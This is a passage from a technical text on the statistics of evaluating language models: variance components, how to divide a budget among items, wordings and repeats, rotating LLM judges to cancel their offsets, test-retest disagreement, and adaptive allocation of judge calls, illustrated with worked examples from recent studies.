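A good estimate of the score distribution does not tell the team where each prompt falls in it. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 prompts for three small open models. They repeated the ranking with five random seeds. Each seed selected a different subset of items, and all the prompts ran on that subset.

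With 50 items from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average correlation between the prompt rankings from two seeds was between 0.456 and 0.763, depending on the model. Du and colleagues report about 40% agreement on the best prompt, meaning that the most frequent winner came first in three of the five seeds for one model and in two of the five for the others. This measure overstates agreement, since the most frequent winner must win at least one seed in five. Two seeds had the same winner 30% of the time for the first model and 10% of the time for the other two, compared with 5% if the winners were chosen at random.

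Using more items improved the correlations but did not always improve the choice of the best prompt. With 200 GSM8K items, the correlation for Phi-3-mini was 0.906, but the prompt that won most often came first in only two of the five seeds. The correlation was high because the bad prompts were easy to identify, but the good prompts' scores were too close together to separate them.

Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest *lower confidence bound*, which is its average score over the seeds minus its standard error. This favours prompts that do consistently well. They tested the rule by using four seeds to choose a prompt and scoring that prompt on the fifth. For the model Qwen2.5-7B with 50 GSM8K items, the rule raised accuracy from 22.8% to 31.2%. But across the nine combinations of model and subset size on GSM8K, it did better than the plain average in three, the same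 in four and worse in two. With only five seeds, this is weak evidence for the rule.

A search that adapts to the results can use its budget better than one that splits it evenly. FormatSpread, by Sclar and colleagues, looks for the best and worst formats with *Thompson sampling*. It counts the right and wrong answers for each format. In each round, it randomly draws a plausible accuracy for each format based on these counts, then runs the format with the highest draw on another small batch of items. Draws vary widely for formats with few results, so these are still sometimes chosen, while formats that keep failing soon stop being chosen. Halfway through the budget, it switches to looking for the lowest accuracy.

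With 320 formats and 51,200 runs, FormatSpread estimated the gap between the best and worst formats to within 1 point, compared with 4 points when the runs were split equally among formats. PromptEval estimated the median well with far fewer runs, only 200. Sclar and colleagues tested the two chosen formats on all the data before calculating the gap. Using the scores from the search instead will tend to overstate the gap, because the search favours formats that were lucky or unlucky with the items they were tested on.

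## Dividing a budget among items, wordings and repeats

To divide its budget well, a team needs to know how much items, wordings and repeats each contribute to the variation in scores. These amounts are the *variance components*. A team that spends its whole budget on extra wordings may find that most of its uncertainty came from having too few items, and extra repeats are wasted if the model nearly always gives the same answer. The team can estimate the variance components from a small pilot, then use them to predict the error of a larger design before paying for it.

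The method comes from *generalizability theory*, which researchers in educational measurement developed for tests whose results depend on the choice of questions and markers. They call the pilot a *G-study* (generalizability study) and the planning step a *D-study* (decision study). Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* applies both to AI evaluations, as does Messing.

### What a pilot measures

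Suppose the team tests one model with the scenario variant and grader fixed. It picks 30 items and 3 wordings, and runs every item 5 times with every wording. That takes 450 calls, where a call is one output plus its grading. The pilot is *crossed*, meaning that every item appears with every wording, so the team can separate four components:

| Component | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
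| Item | 0.15 | Some items are harder than others |
| Wording | 0.002 | Some wordings raise or lower scores on all items |
| Item-by-wording | 0.02 | A wording helps on some items and hurts on others |
| Repeat | 0.05 | The same item and wording give different results on different runs |

The values are invented. They add up to 0.222, the variance of answers scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong from a model with about 67% accuracy.

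To find these values, the team calculates four *mean squares*. Each one measures how widely a set of averages spreads, on a scale where all four would be about equal if the scores contained only repeat noise. In this pilot they would be as follows:

| Mean square | What it contains | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | repeat | 0.05 |
| Item-by-wording | repeat + 5 × item-by-wording | 0.15 |
| Wordings | repeat + 5 × item-by-wording + 150 × wording | 0.45 |
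| Items | repeat + 5 × item-by-wording + 15 × item | 2.40 |

Each multiplier is the number of calls behind each average, which is 5 for each pairing of item and wording, 150 for each wording and 15 for each item. The team can solve for one component at a time. The item-by-wording component is (0.15 − 0.05)/5 = 0.02, the wording component is (0.45 − 0.15)/150 = 0.002, and the item component is (2.40 − 0.15)/15 = 0.15.

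The pilot needs repeats for the second row. With only one answer per pairing, the team could not tell a wording that really fails on an item from an unlucky run.

The estimate for wording is much less precise than the others because it rests on only three wordings. If the true components are those in the first table and the effects are normally distributed, the estimate has a 28% chance of being zero or negative and a 10% chance of being about three times too high. Using 10 wordings, 15 items and 3 repeats, which also takes 450 calls, would cut the chance of a zero or negative estimate to about 16%.

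Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, 2 wordings and 3 repeats (180 calls) to find the largest component, and 3 wordings and 5 repeats for usable estimates of all components. With the larger pilot, his estimates of wording sensitivity had a bias below 4%. Bias is an average over many pilots, so the estimate from a team's single pilot can still be further off. In his simulations, the D-study identified the most useful design change 98% of the time, but this is an easier task than estimating a small component accurately.

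### Predicting the error of a larger design

For a design with N items, V wordings and R repeats, the variance of the model's average score is

error variance = item/N + wording/V + item-by-wording/(N × V) + repeat/(N × V × R)

The standard error is the square root of this. It is a shortened form of Messing's formula, which also has terms for temperature. Suppose the team can afford 600 calls, which would cost $1,104 at the agent price of $1.84 per output. The formula gives these results for four ways to use them:

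| Items | Wordings | Repeats | Item term | Wording term | Other two terms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 0.00075 | 0.00200 | 0.00018 | 0.054 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 0.00025 | 0.00200 | 0.00012 | 0.049 |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 0.00075 | 0.00067 | 0.00012 | 0.039 |
| 30 | 20 | 1 | 0.00500 | 0.00010 | 0.00012 | 0.072 |

Tripling the number of items reduces the standard error only from 5.4 percentage points to 4.9, and the team would have to write 400 new items. Using three wordings instead of three repeats reduces it to 3.9. Using all 20 wordings leaves room for only 30 items and gives the largest standard error of the four options.

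With one repeat, the best ratio of items to wordings is the item component divided by the wording component, here 0.15/0.002 = 75. With 600 calls, this gives about 212 items and 2.8 wordings, so 200 items and 3 wordings is close to the best crossed design.

But the main run doesn't have to be crossed. The team could run each of its 200 items with 3 of the 20 wordings, chosen so that each wording gets 30 items. The wording term then falls to 0.002/20 = 0.0001, and the standard error falls to 0.031. Running each item once, with 10 items per wording, takes only 200 calls and gives a standard error of 0.035, which is still lower than that of the best crossed design in the table. However, the averages for different wordings then come from different items, which makes the wordings harder to compare. A team that wants only the model's average score can use a crossed pilot to estimate the components,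 then spread the wordings across items in the main run.

### Why more items cannot remove wording error

If a wording lowers a model's accuracy by 4 points, the drop will be about the same with 200 items as with 200,000. More items make the average under that wording more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the average over all wordings. With one wording and unlimited items, the standard error in the example would still be √0.002 ≈ 0.045.

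The usual confidence interval ignores this, because it uses only the spread of scores across items. With 600 items and one wording, the usual standard error would be 0.019, but the true one would be 0.049. A "95%" interval would contain the model's average over all wordings only 56% of the time. With 6,000 items this would fall to about 21%, because the interval would narrow while the score would still be off by the effect of the one wording. Messing found the same pattern in simulations. In projections based on real data, he estimates that the usual intervals contain the true value 80% of the time for safety ratings and 49% for ratings of political ideology. When the intervals include the other components, he estimates 93% for both.

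Relying on one judge causes a similar problem, because some judges favour particular systems and adding items does not average this out. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgments to estimate how reliably benchmarks with LLM judges separate the systems they test. A reliability of 1 means that differences between average scores reflect only real differences between systems. With one judge from a panel of nine, scoring one answer at a time, reliability on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench would level off at 0.60 however many items were added, short of the conventional target of 0.8. When the judges compared two answers directly, the limit rose to 0.986.

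### When repeats stop helping

Repeats reduce only the last term of the formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a rule for when to stop adding them. Let x be a model's true average score on an item and let σ² be the variance of its score between runs of that item. With n items and K repeats, the variance of the overall average is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

where E(σ²) is the average of σ² over items. Once E(σ²)/K is much smaller than Var(x), more repeats make little difference.

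In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Compared with asking each item once, asking it twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, four times by half and six times by five-ninths. Unlimited repeats could cut it by only two-thirds.

New items are a better use of the same calls. Doubling the number of items also doubles the number of calls, but it cuts the variance by half instead of a third. A budget of B = n × K calls gives a variance of [K × Var(x) + E(σ²)]/B, which is lowest when K = 1. Repeats therefore make sense mainly when the team has run out of items or new ones are expensive to write. Even then, the team could run the item again with a different wording, which averages out repeat noise just as well and also reduces the wording error.

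*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers of Inspect Evals use the rule. Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 70 evaluations, created by the UK AI Security Institute with two partner organisations. The maintainers run 100 random items 10 times each, calculate the two variances, and look for the K that satisfies the rule. The variance of the 100 item averages still includes a tenth of the repeat variance, so a team should subtract that tenth to get Var(x). In Miller's example, leaving it in would overstate Var(x) by 20%.

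This procedure takes 1,000 calls, which at the agent price would cost $1,840, more than the whole 600-call evaluation costs. Contributors to Inspect Evals often have much less to spend. If they can't afford the full dataset when they check a new implementation against published results, they run a random subset that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the data.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove repeat noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false item correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets half the items right every time and the other half wrong every time. This removes the repeat noise but triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, and adding repeats can't reduce Var(x).

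Items can also come in groups whose results tend to agree. The maths benchmark MGSM, for example, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 questions translated into several languages. Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so a team that enters N = 2,500 in the D-study formula would expect too much precision.

### Comparing two models

Repeats are more useful when the aim is to compare two models on the same items. A hard item tends to lower both models' scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the item variance. The repeat noise remains, because each model's runs vary independently.

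In the invented example, the variance between items under one wording is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. If a second model has the same variance components and the two models' true item scores correlate at 0.9, the item variance of the difference between their scores is 2 × 0.17 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.034, and the repeat variance is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Going from one repeat to three would halve the variance of the difference, but would cut the variance from items and repeats in a single model's score by only 15%.

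In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that repeat noise was typically larger than item noise once results were paired item by item. On the coding test HumanEval, which has 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two models with about 50% accuracy needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeats reduces it to between 2 and 4.

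Wang and Miller therefore don't contradict each other. Item variance usually accounts for most of the error in a single model's score, and pairing removes much of it when two models are compared. Neither pairing nor repeats removes the error from a wording that suits one model better than the other.

### Which accuracy the error refers to

Whether item variance counts as error depends on what the team wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact items in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all similar items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as NIST AI 800-3.

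For benchmark accuracy, the item term disappears, because the team has already run every item that counts. Wordings can be treated in the same way. The 600 answers from 200 items, one wording and three repeats therefore have four different standard errors, depending on the claim:

| Claim | Components that count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these items with this wording | repeat | 0.009 |
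| Accuracy on similar items with this wording | item, item-by-wording, repeat | 0.031 |
| Accuracy on these items with similar wordings | wording, item-by-wording, repeat | 0.047 |
| Accuracy on similar items with similar wordings | all four | 0.054 |

The first two rows correspond to benchmark and generalized accuracy with the wording fixed. Evaluators commonly calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Here the benchmark intervals would be more than three times as wide as necessary. The distinction can change a conclusion, since two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider set of similar questions.

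Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and compared simple averages with *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. The mixed models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they rely on more assumptions about the data.

They also showed that two tests with the same average score can have different variance components. A set of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Compared with the table problems, results on the fallacies varied less from question to question and more between runs of the same question. With a fixed budget for each test, repeating questions would therefore help more on "Formal Fallacies".

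### Safety ratings and MMLU

Messing calls his version of this method *total evaluation error*. He applied it to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, with which he is affiliated. He took responses from four models to 36 requests in areas such as hate speech and self-harm, which gave 141 items after he dropped three. Three judges rated each response as safe or unsafe, using 5 wordings of the judge's instructions, 3 temperatures and 8 repeats. The full grid took 50,760 calls but cost only about $12.

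The judges rated 94% of the responses as safe and were unanimous on most of them. The interaction between item and judge was the largest component of the variance, at 44%, meaning that the judges disagreed about which responses were unsafe. Wording contributed about 4%.

Messing then projected the standard error of 360 designs. Compared with a baseline of one wording, one judge and no repeats, a design with three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% and used nine times as many calls. The full grid of 5 wordings, 3 judges and 8 repeats cut it by only another 3% and used 120 times as many calls as the baseline. Most of the extra calls went to repeats, while the numbers of items and judges stayed the same.

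The 49% reduction comes from a larger budget as well as a better design. With the original budget, using fewer items and more judges lowered the standard error by only 9%.

On MMLU, where a program can check the answers, the largest component was items, at 43.4% of the variance, and wording contributed 0.5%. Messing simulated evaluations that drew on a pool of 200 items, and compared three ways of spending the same budget:

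- one wording with three repeats
- one wording with no repeats, to cover as many items as possible
- whichever mix the D-study recommended, which was more items first and then more wordings

The first two stopped improving once they had used all 200 items. The third kept improving, and at larger budgets its error was about half that of standard single-wording evaluation.

Wording mattered a lot even though it made up only 0.5% of the variance, probably because a design with all 200 items has no item error when the target is accuracy on that same pool. Wording then accounts for much of the remaining error. This would also explain why the 95% intervals from the D-study contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time. They allow for items outside the pool, so they are wider than necessary for estimating accuracy on the pool itself.

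### Judges that the team chose

Messing treats judges as fixed, so his standard error for the safety ratings describes the average verdict of those three judges. It doesn't account for the possibility that three other judges would have been stricter. Adding judges also may not reduce a bias they share. If all of them miss coded hate speech, averaging their verdicts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

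Treating judges as fixed also affects how much extra items help. The formula divides the item-by-judge component by the number of items times the number of judges, so adding items reduces it. In Messing's projections, doubling the items reduced the variance by 38.7%, more than any other single change. Anand treats judges as a sample from a larger set and asks how well they separate the systems. There, the variance from judges' preferences for particular systems limits reliability, and only more judges can reduce it.

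The estimates also depend on which judges are in the pilot. In one of Messing's checks, the item-by-judge interaction made up 60.6% of the variance with three frontier models as judges, 28.3% with three open-weight models, and 23.8% with the original mix of stronger and weaker ones. Anand's limit for MT-Bench rises from 0.60 to 0.80 if the panel drops three judges, one of them deliberately weak, and keeps only the six current ones. A team that changes its judges after the pilot therefore needs to estimate the judge components again.

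The percentages also depend on the statistical scale. When Messing reanalysed the safety ratings in log-odds instead of probabilities, the share from the item-by-judge interaction rose from 44% to 87%. The components stayed in the same order, so their ranking is more reliable than their exact shares.

Averaging over judges can improve accuracy as well as precision. Messing had three judges decide which country each of 50 AI responses favoured, and compared their verdicts with the majority vote of nine people. Single combinations of judge, wording and temperature matched the majority vote 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80% and outperformed 73% of the single combinations. The best single combinations were more accurate, but a team without human labels could not identify them.

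### Small shares and large effects

Sclar and colleagues found gaps of tens of points between prompt formats, which seems to conflict with a wording component of 0.5% or 4%. The two results differ partly because they are expressed in different ways. A variance share compares the effect of wording with all the variation in individual answers, and right-or-wrong answers vary a great deal.

In the 600-call example, wording accounts for only 0.9% of the variance (0.002/0.222), but its standard deviation is 4.5 points of accuracy (√0.002). If the effects follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 20 wordings would differ by about 17 points on average. Someone who tried 10 wordings and reported the best would gain about 7 points over the average wording.

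In the AILuminate study, Messing changed the judge's instructions, while Sclar and colleagues changed the prompts to the models under test. Strict grading may also explain part of the gaps between formats.

An effect that is small on average can be larger under particular judges. Messing used the safety results to simulate a developer who tries several set-ups and reports the best score. The interaction between wording and judge accounted for 46% of the variance that the developer could exploit, more than any other source.

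If the paraphrases in a pilot are too alike, the team may find almost no wording variance, and the D-study will then yield a design with a single wording. Messing had a language model write paraphrases of one instruction, and he regards the resulting estimates as a lower bound, since wordings by different people would probably vary more.

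## Sampling graders

Some judges mark generously and others harshly, and, as with the effect of a wording, adding items does not average this out.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, and had the same five models mark every answer from 1 to 10. The weakest of the five, Qwen 2.5 7B, received these average scores:

| Judge | Average score for Qwen's answers | Difference from the panel mean |
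|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.39 | +1.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | +0.89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.16 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.09 | −1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.99 | −1.14 |

The panel mean, 7.13, is the average over the five judges, and the last column shows each judge's *offset* from it. Offsets would not affect a ranking if each judge had the same offset for every model. But GPT-5.2 marked Qwen's answers 1.04 points below the panel mean and its own only 0.05 below. Offsets also change between benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, a test of mental health support. A team therefore can't remove the offsets by subtracting a standard amount for each judge.

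### Where the error comes from

Zhu and colleagues describe each score that a model receives as a sum:

score = μ + αᵢ + βᵢⱼ + γₖ + εᵢⱼₖ

- **μ** is the panel mean for that model, which is the quantity they want to estimate.
- **αᵢ** is the effect of item *i* (a "scenario" in their paper), since some items suit the model better than others.
- **βᵢⱼ** is the effect of output *j* on that item (a "generation"), since the model answers better on some runs than on others.
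- **γₖ** is the offset of judge *k*. Over the whole panel, the offsets add up to zero.
- **εᵢⱼₖ** is the residual, which covers everything else, including noise in the judge's marking and its reactions to particular items.

Suppose a team uses n items with m outputs each, and K judges drawn at random from a panel of P mark all of them. The variance of the model's average score is

item/n + output/(n × m) + residual/(n × m × K) + (judge/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

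where each word stands for that source's variance component. The judge term does not contain n or m, so only more judges can reduce it. It reaches zero when the whole panel takes part.

For Qwen's answers on MT-Bench, the published variance components are 1.530 for items, 0.266 for outputs, 0.947 for judges and 1.486 for the residual. With one output per item and one judge, the standard error is 0.99 points for 80 items and would still be 0.97 for 8,000.

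### Three ways to spend the same calls

Having all five judges mark every question would remedy this, but it would take five times as many calls. With 80 calls, the team could cover 16 of the 80 questions this way and estimate Qwen's panel mean on similar questions with a standard error of 0.36. If the team instead gave each of the 80 questions to one judge, with each judge marking 16, the standard error would be 0.20.

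In this second plan, CyclicJudge, the team shuffles the items and assigns them to judges 1 to 5 in turn, starting again at judge 1 after judge 5. Each judge's offset then enters the total 16 times, and because the five offsets add up to zero, they cancel. This takes 80 calls, the same as for a single judge. With 82 items, two judges would each mark one extra answer. Even if these were the two most lenient, the error would be only (1.26 + 0.89)/82 ≈ 0.03 points. Shuffling matters because a benchmark may follow a pattern. Without shuffling, if every fifth question were about mathematics, one judge would mark all the mathematics.

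Zhu and colleagues compare rotation with two other plans that use the same number of judge calls per item, B:

- **All judges** mark each output, so the team can afford only B/P outputs per item. The variance is (P × output + residual)/(n × B).
- **One random judge** marks each of B outputs. The variance is (output + judge + residual)/(n × B).
- **Judges in rotation** mark B outputs, one judge to each. The variance is (output + residual)/(n × B).

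These formulas omit the item term, which is the same for all three plans. Having all judges mark the same output wastes calls because all five scores depend on how well the model happened to answer that time. Random assignment uses more outputs, but by chance some judges will mark more of them than others. Rotation also uses more outputs and divides them evenly among the judges.

Here are the results for Qwen with 80 items and five calls per item, 400 in total. The last row shows what happens if one randomly chosen judge marks everything:

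| Plan | Outputs per item | Standard error on these items | Standard error on similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 5 | 0.066 | 0.153 |
| Random judges | 5 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| All judges | 1 | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| One judge throughout | 5 | 0.975 | 0.985 |

Most of the improvement comes from using several judges. Rotation reduces the error by about another 20% for a claim about these 80 questions, but by only about 5% for a claim about similar questions. In the second case, most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

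When a model's answers vary little from run to run, having all judges mark each output is almost as efficient as rotating them. Zhu and colleagues estimated the output component at zero for both Gemini and Claude on MT-Bench, which makes the "all judges" and rotation formulas equal.

### When outputs cost more than judgements

The comparison counts only judge calls. But in the table, rotation uses five outputs per item while the all-judges plan uses one, and outputs cost money too. With a fixed sum to spend on both, the formulas favour having all judges mark each output once the price of an output, divided by the price of a judgement, exceeds

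P × output/residual

For Qwen this is 5 × 0.266/1.486 ≈ 0.9, so having all judges mark each output is already slightly better when an output and a judgement cost the same. Rotating through pairs of judges, so that two mark each output, would be better still.

In the agent version of the invented evaluation, an output costs $1.84. If a judgement cost 5 cents and the variance components resembled Qwen's, having five judges mark every output would cost the same as rotation and give about a third of the variance. Rotation is therefore most useful when outputs are cheap or already stored and judgements are expensive. For example, if the team has stored all 400,000 outputs of the invented evaluation, rotating the three graders takes 400,000 judgements instead of the 1,200,000 needed for all three to mark every output.

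### How often the winner changed

To test the plans, Zhu and colleagues collected the full set of scores. Each model answered all 80 MT-Bench questions 10 times, and all five judges marked each answer, giving 80 × 10 × 5 = 4,000 scores per model. MindEval has 50 scenarios, each a ten-turn session with a simulated patient, and five runs of each gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 scores per model. They then drew 5,000 subsamples under each plan and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's top model.

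With five calls per item on MT-Bench, this happened in 51% of draws with one judge, 33% with random judges, 27% with all judges and 20% with rotation. At 50 calls per item, the rate stayed at about half with one judge but fell to 6.7% with random judges, 2.5% with all judges and 0.2% with rotation. Even with all the data, two of the five judges picked a different winner from the panel, and a third, Qwen, gave its own answers the same average score as Gemini's.

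These rates may overstate the problem, because the top two models were almost tied. The panel gave Gemini an average of 8.75 and GPT-5.2 an average of 8.72, which means many of the "wrong" winners were only 0.03 points behind. The panel's choice also depends on which judges it includes. Without Gemini as a judge, the two models tie at 8.47, according to the published averages.

On MindEval, where the models were further apart, four of the five judges ranked them identically. The single-judge plan produced a different winner from the panel in about 20% of draws, and the other three plans never did. The MindEval results support using several judges, but give no reason to prefer rotation over the other two plans.

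### What rotation does not cancel

Rotation recovers the panel's average, so any bias that all five judges share remains. It also cancels only each judge's *average* offset. If a judge is lenient on creative writing and strict on reasoning, that difference goes into the residual, which shrinks with more calls but does not cancel. Such interactions between item and judge were the largest source of variance in Messing's AILuminate data.

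Giving judges equal turns is also poor value when their prices differ. The four PaperBench judges mentioned earlier cost $8, $66, $120 and $830 per paper. In an equal rotation, the most expensive would grade a quarter of the papers and account for 81% of the cost. Zhu and colleagues leave this problem to future work. One option is to give the expensive judge fewer items, average each judge's scores separately, and then average the results with equal weight. The offsets still cancel, but the final score is noisier because the expensive judge's few items count as much as another judge's many.

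Finally, rotation is designed for estimating averages. When each answer has only one judge, its score depends partly on which judge it was assigned, so the team shouldn't use these scores to decide which individual answers are unsafe.

### The same judge, twice

Individual verdicts can change even when a team reruns a setup without altering anything. The share that change is the setup's *test-retest disagreement*. Yorke measured this in the Arena-Hard study, where the judge always compared the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini.

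On one day in October 2026, Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the other seven instruction setups twice. Every run used the same pinned version of the judge at temperature zero. Yorke gave the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two verdicts to get a win, a loss or a tie for GPT-4.1 mini.

The three default runs gave total scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, a range of 1.2 points. But on average, 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between one default run and another. From the first run to the second, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so most of the changes cancelled out in the total score. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

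One programming prompt included three examples that a program should handle correctly. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed all three. In a May run, the default judge declared GPT-4.1 mini's program the clear winner, but the verdict reversed when Yorke repeated the run in August.

The 21.2% is probably high for judges in general. Yorke chose two models that were close in ability, which produces many near-ties. Yorke also cites Ayyagari (2026), who reran four judges ten times and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts changed. The verdict format may matter too, since the label-only setups had test-retest disagreement of 2.0% to 7.0%.

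### Subtracting the noise

When Yorke switched from the default instructions to criteria that put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes changed. Someone who had run each setup once might conclude that the criteria affect more than a quarter of verdicts, but most of those changes would also have occurred in a plain rerun. Yorke therefore subtracts the average test-retest disagreement of the two setups:

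excess = share changed between setups − (disagreement of setup 1 + disagreement of setup 2)/2

| Change from the default | Outcomes changed | Default rerun | New setup rerun | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description added | 23.3% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy-first criteria | 26.9% | 21.2% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Label only | 41.6% | 21.2% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |

The excess can be smaller than the share of prompts that the new instructions affect. If a prompt has outcome probabilities pₖ under one setup and qₖ under the other, and the runs are independent, its expected excess is ½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)². Suppose GPT-4.1 mini wins a prompt 60% of the time and ties 40% of the time, and the new instructions reverse those figures. Two runs from different setups then disagree 52% of the time, and two runs of the same setup disagree 48% of the time, so the excess is 4 points even though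 the instructions affected that prompt. An excess of 6.7 points could therefore come from a small shift in many prompts or a complete change in a few.

The formula also counts a change in consistency as an effect. When rerun, the label-only judge changes its verdicts much less often than the default does, partly because it calls far more ties. Its excess is 20.5 points over the default's test-retest disagreement alone and 36.0 points over its own.

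Changing the judge model can change many outcomes while barely moving the total. In the May runs, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, 19.0 percentage points more than repeating the default did. However, Yorke ran Gemini only once.

If a sampled multiverse runs each specification only once, every difference between two specifications includes rerun noise, and the largest differences are the most likely to attract attention. The totals from Yorke's three default runs have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, though three runs give only a rough estimate. With that much noise, the totals of 100 identical specifications would still span about 3 points. A team that saw this range and had no repeats might reasonably but wrongly conclude that its evaluation was sensitive to the choice of specification.

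Test-retest disagreement in Yorke's study ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on the setup, so repeating only the main specification is not enough. A team that can't repeat everything could repeat a few randomly chosen specifications for each grader. Regrading stored outputs measures only the judge's noise, so the team also needs to generate new outputs to measure how much the model's answers vary.

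### More calls for contested answers

Reruns mostly change close outcomes. In Yorke's study, a rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties in a separate run, but only about 5% of those with the largest margins. A team that needs a reliable score for each answer can therefore save money by giving more calls to the answers whose scores vary most.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, do this with a single judge. They aim to make the largest error among all the answers as small as possible. If they knew how much the judge's scores for each answer varied, they would send every new call to the answer with the highest

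variance of its scores / number of calls so far

This makes each answer's number of calls proportional to its variance. Take three answers with variances of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5, and a budget of 40 calls. The answers get 2, 8 and 30 calls, so each average has a standard error of 0.22. With an equal split, the third answer's average would have a standard error of about 0.34.

In practice, the team doesn't know the variances, so Saha and colleagues begin with a warm-up in which every answer gets the same number of calls. They then apply the rule to a deliberately high estimate of each variance, which keeps the method from making too few further calls on an answer whose first few scores happened to agree.

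They tested this on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Two small judge models rated every answer from 0 to 4 on each of four qualities, 30 times per quality, and the simulation drew from these stored ratings. With GPT-4.1 nano judging helpfulness, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.413 for the equal split and 0.265 for the adaptive method. The equal split's largest error was still 0.291 after 100,000 calls.

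Saha and colleagues conclude that their adaptive method needs about half as many calls as an equal split. With 50,000 calls, it matched or beat the equal split with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and fell short in the other four. With the same number of calls, it beat the equal split in all eight.

The warm-up alone took 20,164 calls, or about 20 per answer. Most evaluations use far fewer judge calls per answer, so they would run out of budget before the adaptive part began. The warm-up's length also depends on a setting that Saha and colleagues tuned on the same data. With a poorly chosen value, the advantage had almost disappeared by 50,000 calls.

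The rule also suits only some estimands. For the average over all answers, each answer's number of calls should be proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, not their variance. Using the standard deviation spreads the calls more evenly across answers.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the method to several judges with different prices. They show that, for each answer, the team should use the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. If one judge costs 1 cent with a variance of 0.9 and another costs 5 cents with a variance of 0.2, the products are 0.9 and 1.0. The cheaper judge is slightly better, because five of its scores cost the same as one from the other judge and their average has a variance of 0.18 rather than 0.2.

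As before, the method first has to estimate variances, here for each pair of answer and judge. Its errors were smaller than those of an equal split on both artificial data and HelpSteer2. All three judges had the same price in the HelpSteer2 test, so only the artificial data tested the method with unequal prices.

The rule assumes that all judges would give the same average score to an answer if asked often enough. Zhu and colleagues found large differences between judges' averages and designed their method to cancel them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the true score cannot be recovered if judges have biases that nobody can correct. In their HelpSteer2 test, they also made the assumption easier to satisfy by keeping only answers for which all three judges had the same most common score.

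Where the assumption fails, choosing judges by variance can favour one that is consistent for the wrong reasons. The most repeatable setup in Yorke's study combined accuracy-first criteria with label-only output. Its test-retest disagreement was only 2.0%, and it declared a tie on 52.7% of the prompts, compared with 18.5% for the default. Yorke had no correct answers to check most of these verdicts against, so nobody knows whether the extra ties were right. A rule based on price and variance would choose this setup even if they were wrong. At temperature zero, some judges repeat themselves exactly, so their measured variance of zero would make them look perfect.

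## How many specifications are enough, and when to stop

The number of specifications a team needs depends on the estimand. Suppose the 1,200 scores in the invented evaluation have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the team draws specifications at random:

| Aim | Random draws needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate the mean to within 2 points | 24 |
| Estimate the mean to within 1 point | 96 |
| See at least one of the worst 5% of specifications | 59 |
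| Rank the dimensions by influence | about 240 |
| See at least one specification with a particular pair of wording and scenario variant | 299 |
| Be certain that no specification reverses the result | 1,200 |

The figure for influence is only a rough guide, taken from Liu and colleagues, who needed about 20% of a multiverse on average. The last row requires the full grid, and the other four allow a 5% chance of missing the target.

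### Averages and worst cases

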